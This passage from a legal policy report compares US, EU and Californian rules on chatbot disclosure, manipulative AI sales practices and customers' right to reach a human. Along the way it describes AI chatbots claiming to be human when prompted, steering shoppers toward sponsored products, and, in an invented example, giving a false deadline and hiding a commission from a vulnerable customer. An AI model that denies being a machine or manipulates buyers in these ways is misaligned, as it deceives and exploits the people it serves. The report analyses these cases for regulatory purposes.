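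A firm that sells across the country can comply with all four laws using the same disclosure. A first message that says "I'm an AI" and a label that stays on the screen would satisfy the laws of California, New Jersey and Maine, and would qualify the firm for Utah's protection from penalties. The common business objection to following different rules in every state is therefore weak here.

### Colorado's change of course

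Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have set the broadest disclosure rule of any state. It would have required firms to tell every consumer interacting with an AI system that it was AI, unless this was obvious (Colorado General Assembly, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-1-1704*, 2026). The requirement was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect.

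The new law covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential" decisions, such as whether somebody gets a loan, a job or a place to live. From 1 January 2027, firms must give notice when they use it. After a decision against a consumer, the firm has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the technology played, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The consumer can then correct wrong data and request a human review. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the firm must provide this review only where it is "commercially reasonable", but the reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the software.

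This law exempts language systems used only to provide information, and it does nothing for Emma's customer. A bank's chatbot could explain its loan rates without any notice, but the bank would have to give one if the chatbot also scored applications and its score affected the outcome. An explanation and a human review would help a rejected loan applicant far more than knowing that a bot answered their first question.

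Enforcement may be slow. The attorney general must normally give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, a requirement that ends in 2030. Consumers cannot sue under the act. The AI company x.AI had challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce that act or its replacement until two weeks after a ruling on the company's request for an injunction.

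### Why counts of chatbot laws mislead

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states that had passed laws on chatbots by June 2026, with a twelfth, Hawaii, about to follow. These laws typically require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and to respond safely when a user mentions self-harm, and they add further protections for children. They are a different kind of law from those that entitle shoppers to know when they are talking to a bot, so the count includes California, New York, Washington and others, but not New Jersey, Utah or Maine.

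Many of these state laws apply only to companion chatbots. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) reports that Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, defines these as systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship with a user" and excludes bots used only for customer service. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243 New Compliance Requirements for Operators of AI Companion Chatbots* (2025) describes a similar exclusion in California's companion law, SB 243. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) attributes much of the recent legislation to concern about children, who need protection from manipulative companions more urgently than from ordinary advertising.

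Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition, which covers any publicly available AI service that primarily simulates human conversation. Even this definition may not cover shops' chatbots. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House approved it in April, excluded bots designed mainly for shopping, payments, returns or customer service. The Senate then amended the bill, and Governor Polis signed it on 29 May. If the final law kept the exclusion, it will require ChatGPT, but not Emma, to remind people that it is an AI.

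The exclusions can also be narrower than they look. California's exclusion covers a bot used "only" for customer service and similar business purposes. While SB 243 was still a bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it might cover business assistants that people could also use for companionship. A running shop might have to comply if its bot remembers that a customer is training for a marathon and asks about it every week.

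Violating SB 243 could be expensive because the law allows individuals to sue, as National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) points out. SB 1001 gives shoppers no such right, so in California a person whose companion chatbot conceals that it is a bot has a more direct legal remedy than a customer who bought a mattress from Emma.

### Federal law

No federal statute requires every business chatbot to identify itself. DLA Piper writes that the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices will often require disclosure, but only when consumers don't expect a bot and its presence is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

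In the 2019 sales experiment, hardly anybody on the loan calls noticed the bot, and sales collapsed when it identified itself at the start. This is very strong evidence that its presence was unexpected and material. The case against a website's chat window would be weaker, because many visitors now expect a bot there, and Javo, which introduced itself as an AI, sold about as well as human staff. The same firm could therefore have to disclose its bot on the telephone but not on its website.

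General state laws against deception can also apply to undisclosed bots, so customers have some protection even in states without a bot law. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) warns firms that undisclosed bots may lead to claims under these laws.

The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). On 11 December the president issued an executive order requiring the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026, but LexBlog reported after the deadline that the list had not appeared. The Justice Department also set up a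 task force to challenge state laws in court, and the White House proposed legislation in March.

None of this had overridden any state's law by June 2026, and only Congress or a court can do so, according to a guide by the technology vendor GLACIS (2026). Colorado repealed its own act, though outside pressure may have contributed, since Davis Wright Tremaine cites industry opposition and x.AI's lawsuit as reasons for the change. If Congress overrode the states' bot laws, the federal ban on deception would remain. Customers would lose most where laws like New Jersey's require a firm to disclose its bot even if nobody can show that the disclosure would have changed a sale.

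### Knowing that it is a machine

These laws can be criticised for focusing on whether customers know they are talking to a bot, rather than on whether they know the seller's incentives and instructions. A customer who learns that Emma is a bot still doesn't know that the shop earns more on one mattress than another, or that it has told Emma to recommend the more profitable one. The book-shopping bot steered people even though they could see that it was a chatbot. In the experiment on political opinions, a card quoting the bot's instructions worked much better than a label saying that the content was AI-generated.

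The wording of a disclosure could even mislead consumers about whose interests the bot serves. Utah's law accepts a statement that the bot is "an artificial intelligence assistant", but an assistant normally works for the person it is helping, and Emma works for the shop.

Utah has gone further for users of mental health chatbots. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), these chatbots may advertise a specific product during a conversation only if they clearly identify the advertisement. State chatbot laws rarely require this kind of commercial disclosure. People who mention mental health troubles to a shop's chatbot have no equivalent protection.

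Supporters of identity disclosure can reply that it requires little of firms. The California Assembly committee's staff noted that a firm can put the disclosure in the bot's first message or in a banner beside the chat. It is harder to ensure that the bot never denies being a bot. The staff's analysis describes a voice bot from the company Bland AI that was easily persuaded to claim to be human, despite instructions to disclose what it was. But a firm can test for this before launch, and a permanent label at least gives the customer a reason to doubt a false answer.

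Customers can also act on the disclosure. More than half of those in the loan experiment hung up once they knew they were talking to a bot. Others might stay and keep a screenshot, as Moffatt did, or repeat a question without worrying about being rude. Somebody with a complicated complaint can ask for a person sooner, although the disclosure laws don't require the firm to provide one. California takes up that issue separately in AB 1609.

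Disclosure is therefore most useful where customers would otherwise believe they were talking to a person, especially on the telephone, where human and artificial voices are now hard to tell apart. California's law covers only online accounts, so it probably misses those calls. In a shop's chat window, where many people already expect a bot, it is more important to disclose the firm's interest in the sale. A shop could disclose both in one line, such as "I'm an AI, and we earn more on some of the mattresses I recommend", but none of the laws in the table requires it to disclose what it earns.

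## European law on business chatbots

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires chatbots like Emma, the mattress shop's bot, to make clear that they are machines. Consumer law that is almost twenty years older determines whether the shop must also disclose who profits from Emma's advice. Neither law gives customers a general right to speak to a person.

### Telling customers that Emma is a bot

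Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the company responsible for an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article's current wording. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, to old chatbots as well as new ones. The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, confirms the date. A grace period until 2 December covered only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect.

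The duty to identify a bot applies regardless of the shop's intentions, unlike in California, and covers complaints as well as sales. It also covers telephone calls and conversations that the bot starts, so a bot like the one that sold loans in 2019 would probably have to identify itself. But simple programs that send prepared answers according to fixed rules don't count as AI under the Act, so a bank customer using an old keyword bot may get no notice.

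The Act places this duty on the "provider", which develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that only uses somebody else's system is a "deployer" and has no duty under Article 50(1). If the mattress shop rents a finished chatbot from a software company, the software company must build in the notice.

Many shops will be providers without realising it. In July the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its detailed *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). They treat an organisation as a provider if it develops a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name. A company is also a provider if it modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. A shop that builds Emma on a rented language model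 therefore can't assume that OpenAI or Google will handle the disclosure.

A shop that rents a chatbot, renames it "Emma" and adds a page of instructions changes it much less than retraining would, so the software company would probably remain the provider. The company would then have to ensure that customers are told they are dealing with AI for as long as the system is in service, whoever is using it. This could be difficult, because one added line in the instructions can stop many models from disclosing that they are AI. A notice in the chat window that the shop cannot remove would be safer than relying on the model.

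In the guidelines, the European Commission also considers a generic reference to an "assistant" too ambiguous to satisfy the law by itself. It does not discuss "virtual assistant", but that name is ambiguous too, since it is also a job title for people who do office work remotely. "AI-powered assistant" is acceptable, and the Commission uses it in an example of a spoken notice. Emma's name and the photo of a smiling woman would need a plain statement beside them, such as "You are interacting with an AI system". The shop could not put this statement only in its terms and conditions, or rely on a line elsewhere on its website saying that its services use AI.

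Customers must get the notice no later than their first interaction with the bot, and at the start of each session. That rules out disclosing the bot after the customer has decided, the approach that cost the loan company least. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, for example in financial advice, insurance and complaints. Providers must also make sure the bot discloses what it is when someone asks or seems confused about this. A customer who asks whether Emma is married should therefore be told that Emma is a machine, although the question is probably too indirect to trigger Utah's rule.

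The European Commission would limit the exception for obvious cases, where no notice is necessary, to those with "almost no doubt left". It reasons that people can know chatbots exist and still not recognise one, which leaves a shop little room to argue that it needs no notice because everybody now expects a bot in a chat window. The Commission counts coding tools for professional developers and characters in single-player video games as obvious cases, but not help-desk chatbots whose replies people may take for a human's.

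The Commission's guidelines are stricter than the Act's wording suggests. Article 50 makes an exception where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with a bot. The Commission would rule out this exception for bots open to the general public if that public includes vulnerable people to whom this is less obvious, and nearly every shop has such customers. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on EU law, could interpret the exception less strictly.

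A firm does not have to give the notice if its staff properly review and send the replies that an AI drafts, because the customer is then dealing with a person. It is not enough that staff could step in.

The Commission adds a requirement for AI agents that book, negotiate or buy things. They must disclose whom they are acting for, as well as that they are AI. This would help a customer who thinks an insurer's agent is neutral, but the customer still would not learn from the disclosure which policy earns the insurer the most.

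A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A shop with a turnover of 2 million euros could be fined up to 60,000 euros, and a retailer with a turnover of 10 billion euros up to 300 million. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

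### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI outright, including some forms of manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban on manipulation into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
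2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If a real shop used the version of the book-shopping bot instructed to persuade people without their noticing, it would be using an AI system, and the instructions look purposefully manipulative. About 41% of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected by chance, which is decent evidence that the bot distorted their choices. But the case against the shop would fail because a reader who got a slightly less enjoyable novel has not been significantly harmed.

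The vacuum cleaner example leads to the same result, since each customer lost only 2. Together, the 10,000 customers lost 20,000, and the Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a lawyer could try adding up the losses. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an official copy of the passage that explains the ban, refers to harms that build up over time. That seems to fit one person whom a chatbot persuades to spend a little every night better than thousands of people who each lose a little once. Under the same passage, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

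A high threshold makes sense for this kind of ban. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly for that reason. A ban on all persuasion that left a customer slightly worse off would cover much ordinary selling, and honest firms would struggle to know what was allowed.

The ban could still apply to some sales bots. *Recital 29* counts serious damage to a person's financial interests as significant harm, and a related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them easy to exploit. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24* mentions one example of such exploitation, insurance pricing that uses people's circumstances to charge poorer customers more. A bot that talks somebody who can't pay the rent into a payday loan would be a plausible case. The firm need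 not have intended the harm or the manipulation. The European Commission explains that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, so a lender could break the law by training its bot on the conversations that sold the most loans.

The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. By February 2026, no authority had announced any action under it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

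### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers ordinary selling, whether or not the seller uses AI. Each member state writes the rules of an EU directive into its own law, and the German court that ruled against Aesthetify over its chatbot's false medical titles was applying Germany's version.

The directive prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' decisions. It describes three kinds of unfair practice. A misleading action gives consumers false information or deceives them with true information. A misleading omission leaves out something they need for an informed decision, or conceals a commercial purpose that isn't apparent from the context. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair their freedom of choice. Each must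 also be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to show that they affected anyone's decision.

Judges may decide for themselves how the average consumer would typically react because, according to the directive's preamble, the test is not statistical. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the decisions of even this reasonably careful consumer. If a practice targets a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group, but it is unclear how this applies to a chatbot that adapts to each user.

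### A hidden commission and a false deadline

In an invented example, a manufacturer pays a shop 60 euros for every Cloud mattress sold by the shop's chatbot, Emma. A customer tells Emma that they have just had a back operation and need a bed by Friday. Emma recommends the Cloud as "the best choice for your back" and warns that the price of 390 euros ends at midnight. The price has been the same since March, and Emma doesn't mention the 60-euro payment.

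The false deadline is the easiest part to deal with. The annex prohibits seeking an immediate decision by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time. A court or authority can require the shop to provide evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

The hidden payment is a harder case. The shop would argue that everybody knows it wants to sell mattresses, and that no shop has to publish its margins. This is a good defence of an ordinary margin, but it is weaker for a payment from a manufacturer, because Emma presented the recommendation as advice about the customer's back.

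The shop could also cite the book experiment, in which a warning and a label did not reduce sponsored choices by a statistically significant amount, and claim that disclosing the payment would not have changed the customer's decision. An authority could reply that the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, and that the law does not require a statistical test. If it did, firms with the most persuasive bots would have the best defence, because their customers would be the least likely to act on a disclosure.

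A more recent entry in the annex may avoid this argument. It prohibits search results that conceal advertising or payment for a higher ranking, and a customer who asks Emma for the best mattress under 400 euros is arguably making a search. But lawmakers wrote the entry with lists of results in mind, so it less clearly covers a bot that recommends a single product.

The customer's operation could make the practice aggressive. When courts assess pressure, they consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The shop would deny knowing about the operation, since no employee had read the chat. Its denial would be weaker if its software had stored the operation in the customer's record and Emma's instructions were to mention deadlines to people in pain.

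| What Emma did | Type of practice | What an authority must prove | What the shop must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed the price ended at midnight | On the list of banned practices | Emma wrote it to get a quick decision | The deadline was real, if the court asks |
| Called the Cloud the best for the customer's back | Misleading action | The claim was false or deceptive and likely to affect the decision | The claim was accurate, if the court asks |
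| Hid the 60 euros | Misleading omission | The average consumer needed to know, and hiding it was likely to affect the decision | Usually nothing |
| Used the operation to hurry the customer | Aggressive practice | Emma exerted undue influence that significantly impaired free choice | Usually nothing |

Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. A customer who kept a screenshot of the midnight deadline has a reasonable claim. In a 2015 case about the cable company UPC, the Court of Justice ruled that giving wrong information to a single consumer can be an unfair practice, so the customer would not have to show that Emma misled anyone else.

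### Why personalised conversations are hard to prove

A screenshot is much less useful for proving steering. It may show Emma praising the Cloud, but a bot giving honest advice might have praised it too. Somebody would have to compare many conversations to see the bias, and only the shop has them.

An investigator could pose as a customer. If Emma claims a false deadline in one chat out of 50, an investigator who holds 100 chats has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. But if Emma does this only with people who mention both pain and an urgent need, an investigator who asks only about prices and delivery will never see it. A regulator can record a television advertisement because it is the same for every viewer, but to test a chatbot, the regulator first has to guess which customer to imitate.

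Consumer authorities have a better method in cross-border cases, where EU law lets them demand documents and data from a firm. Finding an instruction such as "promote the Cloud" would settle much of the argument. But the shop may not have written one. It could have tested twenty versions of Emma and kept the one that earned the most, without knowing why it sold so many Clouds. Consumer organisations can also take firms to court, but they usually have far less access to internal records.

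The best argument for the reversed burden of proof that Helberger and colleagues proposed in 2021 is that the shop has the logs and could compare what Emma wrote about each mattress, which the customer can't do. A small shop might reasonably object to having to prove its innocence whenever a customer dislikes a recommendation. One compromise would be to require an explanation from the firm only after an authority has shown a suspicious pattern.

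### Reaching a person

The Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to let customers contact them quickly and communicate with them efficiently. A German federation of consumer organisations argued that Amazon had broken this rule by not displaying a telephone number. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled, in case C-649/17, that sellers do not always need to provide one. According to *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, an article by the chatbot supplier Unless, the court accepted that online chat or a call-back service could be enough, provided customers could find it easily, get through quickly and communicate efficiently. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had considered Amazon's automated call-back more efficient than a call centre.

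The ruling now gives sellers less leeway than it appears to. The court relied on the phrase "where available", which then applied to telephone numbers and email addresses. An amendment removed that phrase, though Unless still quotes it, and since May 2022 online sellers have had to provide both a telephone number and an email address. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) concludes that a chatbot can't replace the contact routes that the law requires.

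However, a telephone number does not guarantee that a person will answer. The directive requires quick and efficient contact but does not mention human staff. A shop whose voice bot answers immediately and solves the problem could fairly argue that it complies. A bot that offers four times to connect a customer and never does so, as PayPal's did, would have trouble meeting the same standard. The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law, the Digital Fairness Fitness Check, found that consumers had no cross-sector right to demand a human when dealing with a chatbot, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* also reports.

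Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which member states have had to apply since 19 June 2026, gives customers a right to human contact when they buy financial services such as loans and insurance online or by telephone. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, customers who ask for a person before they sign the contract must get one. After signing, they have this right only "in justified cases", so a customer whose money has gone missing has to argue that the case is justified.

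EU payment law may help a customer with missing money more than a conversation with a chatbot. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after the customer reports it. The bank can't simply leave the customer to prove that they did not approve the payment, but the customer still needs a working way to report it.

Reports in July 2026 that Europeans could soon insist on talking to a human probably refer to the right in financial services. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, by Wilson on the website of the Irish radio station Newstalk, said "shoppers" would have this right under rules that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing. Wilson did not name the law, but the department and the date both suggest that it was the financial services directive. If so, the right covers someone applying for a loan to buy a mattress,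 but not someone complaining to the shop about it.

Spain's customer service act of December 2025 is broader. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as electricity and telecommunications. They may not rely on automated answers alone and must let customers speak to a person on request. The act sets a target of connecting 95% of callers who ask for a person within three minutes. This prevents a company from formally offering a handoff and then employing too few people to answer. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt, so there is no evidence yet of how well the act works.

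### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It aims to protect consumers as well online as offline, according to the Commission's *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026). As of December, it is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must approve it, as Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers* notes. The AI Act's duty to disclose bots took more than five years to go from proposal to application.

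The new act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives enforcement as the main reason for this change, because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The act would apply twelve months after entering into force, which the blog describes as short for a law that affects almost every website selling to consumers.

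Article 10 may be the most important part for chatbots. It would prohibit traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule for online platforms, but this one would cover any trader, including a small mattress shop. It would also let the Commission add manipulative designs to a list of banned ones without a new law. A chat window is surely part of an online interface, but it is less certain that describing one mattress warmly and another flatly would count as "operating" that interface.

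Other provisions would affect how firms use what they learn from chats. The proposal would ban targeted advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health, so a shop could not use the back operation to choose which ads the customer sees. The Commission's preferred plan had also included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising does not contain it. The ban on using sensitive data would often not cover vulnerabilities such as debt and loneliness.

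The rule would ban harmful personalised prices only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. If a shop learned from a chat that an adult who is not vulnerable would pay up to 400 euros, the rule would not stop it from using that information to set a price.

Consumer and digital rights groups broadly support the project but want it to go further. BEUC had argued before the proposal that existing law does not adequately address unfair online practices. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked for a ban on the virtual currencies that games sell for real money. The Commission proposed only that traders show the real price and switch these currencies off for minors unless a parent agrees. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the campaign network European Digital Rights welcomes the new prohibitions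 but thinks the proposal leaves too much work to users. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

Technology and retail associations argued before the proposal that existing law already covers most manipulative practices, and that authorities should enforce it better before adding more rules. The Fitness Check partly supports this view, since it found the existing directives still fit for purpose in principle. Emma's false deadline, for example, has been illegal for two decades. The argument is weaker for the hidden commission, where enforcement is difficult partly because of what an authority has to prove.

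Independent lawyers have reservations too. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) find many valuable ideas in the proposal but question its scope and coherence. They leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

The proposal's effect on human contact would matter most to customers who are stuck with a chatbot and can't reach a person. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the consultation before the 2024 review included the idea of a right to speak to a human when making a complaint. That right is not among the main measures Telecompaper lists, which are a ban on dark patterns, more disclosure by influencers and easier cancellation. Easier cancellation would still help customers such as the gym member who has to turn down three discount offers before leaving.

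### The gaps found in 2021

Since Davida examined EU consumer law in 2021, the AI Act's disclosure rule has come into force, and the Commission's guidelines have made it harder for firms to evade the rule by giving a bot a vague name or putting the notice in the small print. European customers who don't realise they are talking to a bot now have much better protection, at least in law.

The law has changed less for customers who know that Emma is a bot but don't know how it influences them. The current directive gives special protection to people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The Digital Fairness Act would add serious misfortunes and circumstances to that list, which could cover the person recovering from an operation. It would probably not cover a healthy customer whose past chats have revealed which arguments work on them. DSA Observatory (2026), a research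 project at the University of Amsterdam, proposed in May that exploiting digital asymmetry should in itself breach a trader's duty of professional diligence. That would also protect the healthy customer, but courts would have to distinguish exploiting an advantage from making a relevant suggestion.

Davida also wanted authorities to be able to examine how a chatbot works. Market surveillance authorities can now investigate whether consumers are told they are talking to a bot, and consumer authorities can demand documents in cross-border cases. But the AI Act's detailed logging rules apply to high-risk systems, and a shop's sales bot normally isn't one. An inspector may therefore find no record of which versions of Emma the shop tested or why it kept the current one.

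## California and New York City rules on reaching a human

European law lets customers insist on speaking to a person only in some countries and industries. In the United States, California has passed a law that lets customers of very large companies reach a person instead of a chatbot. New York City has proposed a rule that would also penalise firms whose automated systems repeatedly take customers through the same steps.

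### What California's AB 1609 requires

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide. Emma's mattress shop is presumably far too small, but the law should cover big banks, airlines and retail chains.

Under AB 1609, a large firm may not present its customer service chatbot as a human, and must clearly disclose the bot if a reasonable person would probably mistake it for a human. The rule applies whether or not the firm intends to deceive people, unlike SB 1001, California's 2018 bot law, which requires such intent. The firm must give the notice in the medium the bot uses, so a voice bot must say it aloud. A large lender that used a modern bot for sales calls like those in the 2019 experiment would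 probably have to disclose that it was a bot.

The law's main purpose is to let customers reach an employee. During business hours, a firm must give them a simple way to ask for one on every platform it uses for customer service. A menu option or a spoken request is enough. The firm must then make a good-faith effort to either connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them a specific time, within one business day, when an employee will call. Pharmacies may instead return the call within one business hour. Once the customer reaches someone, the firm must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

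A firm with a phone line for customers must also show the number clearly on its website. A firm without a phone line doesn't have to set one up, as long as customers can promptly reach an employee in some other way.

### The missing $180 under the new law

Suppose the customer with the unexplained $180 payment lives in California and uses a large bank. They notice the payment at 7 pm on a Friday and ask the bank's chatbot for a person. The bank's service staff work from 8 am to 6 pm on weekdays, or 50 of the 168 hours in a week. This schedule fits the law's definition of regular business hours, so the bot can tell the customer to try again on Monday. The bank may choose to take fraud reports at night, but AB 1609 doesn't require it to.

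At 9 am on Monday the customer asks again. The lines are busy, so the bot offers an appointment at 8:45 the next morning, which also complies. The employee who calls puts the customer on hold twice for ten minutes, then says another department must approve the refund. More than three and a half days after first asking for help, the customer has spoken to a human but still doesn't have the $180.

The bank has not broken AB 1609. The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support on the firm's behalf. It doesn't require this person to be able to solve the problem, so a contractor reading from a script would qualify.

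The bank might have complied even if the customer had waited two hours on Monday and never gotten an appointment. Under the law, a firm makes a good-faith effort if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. That protects a firm from liability for one unusually busy morning, which seems fair. But the law doesn't set a minimum share of requests that must meet the deadline. Spain's law does, at 95% within three minutes, which an inspector can check against call records. In California, a prosecutor would have to argue that the bank's staffing plan was unreasonable.

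Only a public prosecutor can bring a case, so the customer can do no more than complain, and a penalty would not get the $180 back. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each customer left waiting counted as one, 1,000 of them could cost a firm almost $10 million, or 2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

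The customer's rights may also depend on the type of account. AB 1609 covers only services that people pay for, and leaves out those that "offer a free option" alongside a paid one. This means companies don't have to staff a helpline for millions of people using a free app. But read literally, the bill could also exclude a free account at a bank that sells a premium one, and perhaps even paying ChatGPT subscribers, because ChatGPT has a free plan. The bank's argument would be weaker if its free account carried overdraft fees. Courts may have to decide how far the exclusion extends.

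The law exempts credit reporting agencies and hospitals, even when patients are asking a hospital about a bill. It also exempts telephone and water services if they comply with the state utility commission's rules. The exemption for credit reporting agencies is the hardest to justify because people can't take their business elsewhere if an agency ignores their calls, though they can dispute an error under federal law.

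The law could also miss people who never became customers, because it identifies Californians by their account address. For example, the person a debt collector pursued for money they said they didn't owe had no account.

### From five minutes to fifteen

Rick Chavez Zbur, a member of the California Assembly, introduced the bill in January 2026 with a much stricter rule. According to his office's announcement, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, customers would get a live representative within five minutes of a request, by chat or telephone.

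| Version | Time to reach a person | Total time on hold | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Meet the limits |
| April 2026 | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Make a good-faith effort |
| Final law | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | 1 hour | Make a good-faith effort, which reasonable standards can satisfy |

The March version would also have required firms to provide telephone support, even if they did all their business online. An amendment of 14 April turned the time limits into a requirement to make a good-faith effort, "significantly reducing the compliance burden", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026).

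In the April version, customers would still have received an estimate of the wait. They could have chosen whether to stay in line or make an appointment, and whether to communicate by text, email or phone. The final law lets the firm choose, so a customer who would rather wait can be given an appointment instead. Because the law was meant to give customers more control, this was arguably a bigger concession than the extra ten minutes. The legislature also removed the attorney general's power to write regulations, which could have clarified what counts as a good-faith effort.

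Another change strengthened the bill. The April version covered only firms that offered a customer service chatbot, so a company could have avoided the rules by removing its bot. The final law covers large firms whether or not they offer one.

An invented example shows why firms resisted a fixed limit. An airline has 20 employees answering calls, and each can handle six an hour. A storm then brings 300 requests for a person in one hour. The staff take 120 calls, so 180 people are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the last of them will wait another hour and a half. To cut that last wait to 15 minutes, the airline would need 40 employees for that hour. If it can offer appointments, it can keep its 20 employees and call the other 180 people back during the afternoon. But the airline could also use appointments on ordinary days to avoid hiring enough staff.

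### The case for a right to a person

The Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include customer service staff, sponsored the bill. Other unions and the advocacy group TechEquity supported it. They argued that chatbots often misunderstand complicated problems and repeat scripted answers, which can have serious consequences. A coalition of unions cited someone who can't reach a pharmacist and people who lose hours of work trying to rearrange an appointment.

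The unions also wanted to protect jobs. The Assembly committee's staff took this concern seriously, noting that many customer service jobs pay well and don't require a college degree. This concern doesn't weaken the argument about consumers, but it may help explain why the law guarantees customers access to a person but not a solution to their problem.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) begins by saying that chatbots have become increasingly common "and everybody hates them". The surveys the two committees cite are a little less one-sided. In one by the polling company Ipsos, 85% of respondents said they usually needed a human to solve their problem, but 35% said chatbots solved problems effectively.

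In another survey, a company asked 594 consumers how long they would wait for a person if an AI assistant were available immediately. Of these, 81% would wait at least a minute, but only about 23% would wait more than five. Most would therefore find California's 15 minutes too long, although somebody missing $180 would presumably wait longer than somebody asking about opening hours.

The Senate committee also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in July 2025 that AI could already do everything a company's support agents could, and that "it does not make mistakes". If that were true, a right to speak to a person would cost firms very little, because hardly anyone would use it.

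### Objections from business

The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of eleven business groups, argued that deadlines would make service worse. Its best example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. The firm has to confirm the death and the caller's identity and legal authority. An employee under pressure to finish quickly might give the pension to a fraudster.

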